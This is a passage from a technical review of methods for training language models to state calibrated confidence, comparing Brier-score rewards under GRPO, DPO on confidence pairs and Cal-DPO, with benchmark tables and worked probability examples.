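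Some proper scores can make this reward favor deliberately wrong answers. If the log score replaces the Brier score, answering A with 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The wrong answer gets the higher reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded scores avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

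They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
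| Same model, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. On the other tests, it gave the best calibration of the four, but its ECE was still high, at 0.21, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

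Part of the improvement came from a written analysis of uncertainty, which lengthened the average reply from 113 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to just 0.34, so the reward contributed much more than the prompt.

In a similar experiment on mathematics, the Brier reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%. A separate classifier matched that ECE and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it required running a second large model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence during its reasoning as well as at the end.

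### Does a calibration reward interfere with learning?

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy with the Brier reward. They compared it with ordinary GRPO and their own method, using Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks. Their method matched GRPO's accuracy and beat the Brier reward's by 4.3 points. It also lowered ECE from 0.435 for the original model to 0.128.

They explain the cost with a proof that, in an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy partly opposes the update that improves calibration. The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration update, although higher accuracy would itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Damani and colleagues' theorem also shows that one policy can be best for both accuracy and calibration, so the conflict is between the training updates rather than the goals.

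To solve this, they reward the reasoning and the confidence statement separately, and each reward changes only its own tokens. They also judge confidence partly against the share of correct answers in a group of samples, because a single outcome is a noisy target. This matters most for the reward they analyse, which is based on the absolute gap between confidence and outcome. If confidence on the 60/40 question is judged only against single outcomes, the average gap is smallest at 100% confidence.

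The group average helps if the policy's answers vary. If 60% of its samples on a question are right, the average is close to 60%. But if the policy has already collapsed onto one answer, every group is entirely right or entirely wrong, so this part of the method would help little.

### DPO on pairs that differ in stated confidence

Long answers contain many claims, and one number can't describe them all. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims with a confidence for each. After supervised training and reinforcement learning on the format, they use DPO to teach the confidence values:

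1. The model writes a set of claims with confidence values.
2. An automatic checker compares each claim with evidence from a search.
3. A larger language model rewrites the confidence values and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the claims alone. It aims for values above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and close to 0 for unsupported ones.
4. DPO treats the corrected version as preferred and the original as rejected.

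The two versions make the same claims, so the preference between them depends only on their confidence. Under GRPO, two sampled responses usually make different claims, and their differences in accuracy far outweigh their differences in calibration. When Liu and Wang combined correctness and the Brier score in one GRPO reward, about 95% of the stated confidence values ended up above 0.9.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on FactBench, a test of factual accuracy in long answers. The GRPO rows use a version of the Brier score that rebalances right and wrong claims.

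| Training after the format stage | Claims right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| DPO on confidence pairs | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| GRPO on the Brier score | 78.5% | 0.136 | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| GRPO on correctness and the Brier score | 83.9% | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.621 |
| DPO on confidence pairs, then GRPO on correctness | 84.4% | 0.136 | 0.195 | 0.667 |

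DPO improved the ranking of right and wrong claims, but ECE didn't improve and the Brier score got worse. Liu and Wang emphasise AUROC because a model can get a low ECE by stating its average accuracy every time. That objection to ECE is fair, but it is weaker against the Brier score, which also rewards separating right claims from wrong ones. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same claims, the DPO model would have had a Brier score of 0.144 by stating its average accuracy, 82.5%, for every claim, which is much better than the 0.214 it got.

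The results were better on biographies, where the same DPO stage cut ECE from 0.438 to 0.195 and the Brier score from 0.446 to 0.266. The original model, with confidence taken from its token probabilities, had a lower ECE of 0.124, but only 46% of its claims were right, compared with 65% after DPO.

### What can confidence pairs guarantee?

DPO's loss guarantees a good prediction of which version is labelled as preferred. Whether this produces calibrated statements depends on the rule for choosing the preferred number.

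Suppose claims of some type are right 60% of the time, and the model can state either 90% or 10% confidence. The procedure marks 90% as the preferred reply when the claim is right, which happens in 60% of the pairs. If the model starts out equally likely to state either number, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 states 90% in 98.3% of its replies. Xie and colleagues saw a similar jump when they used DPO to train "Yes" and "No" verdicts. At β = 1, the policy would state 90% in 60% of its replies and 10% in the rest. Its stated confidence would average 58%, close to the true 60%, but each individual statement would be off by 30 or 50 percentage points.

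Letting the model output 60% doesn't restore calibration if the training procedure always favors the number closer to the outcome. For claims that are right 60% of the time, 100% is closer than 60% whenever the claim is right, so it wins 60% of the comparisons. The Brier score favors 60%. Moving from 60% to 100% improves the score by 0.16 when the claim is right but worsens it by 0.64 when the claim is wrong, for an average loss of 0.16. A preference label records which number scored better but not by how much, and the Brier score is proper because it counts the size of the difference.

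The guarantee holds again if the preferred number is a good forecast. A trainer could group similar claims, find that 60% of them are right, and prefer "60%" to any other number for every claim in the group. Because every comparison would favor the same number, a small β would only make the policy output "60%" more consistently. DPO can therefore teach calibration if the calibrated numbers are already in the data. Liu and Wang's procedure only partly does this, since its value of 0.5 reflects weak evidence but its high and low values depend on how individual claims turned out. That may be why it improved ranking more reliably than calibration.

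*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) instead uses DPO to prefer confidence statements that match the model's token probabilities, without checking whether its answers are right. If the model gives A a probability of 98.3% on the 60/40 question, perfect training would make its stated confidence 98.3%. That statement would accurately describe the model's probabilities but still be overconfident.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline in ranking under GRPO to its linear objective, and they aim only to improve ranking. Their method replaces that objective with a logistic loss on pairs of right and wrong responses. It excludes right answers to which the original model gave very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it gave very high probability, since these may contain mostly sound reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method improved ranking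 by up to 15% over GRPO, with similar or better accuracy. The loss depends only on differences between responses, so it wouldn't change if every response's average log-probability rose by the same amount. It therefore can't show whether the model's overall confidence is right.

### Cal-DPO calibrates rewards, not answers

*Cal-DPO* (2024), short for calibrated direct preference optimisation, uses "calibrated" in a different sense. To DPO's loss on the difference between two log density ratios, it adds a squared loss that pulls each ratio towards a specific value,

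log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y)/β,

where r is the true reward. The paper calls a policy that satisfies this equation "scale calibrated".

Such a policy can still be badly overconfident. On the 60/40 question, a 60% preference for A corresponds to a reward gap of log 1.5, or 0.405. At β = 0.1, scale calibration requires the two log ratios to differ by 4.05. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the policy must give A 98.3%, the same probability that DPO reaches at its optimum.
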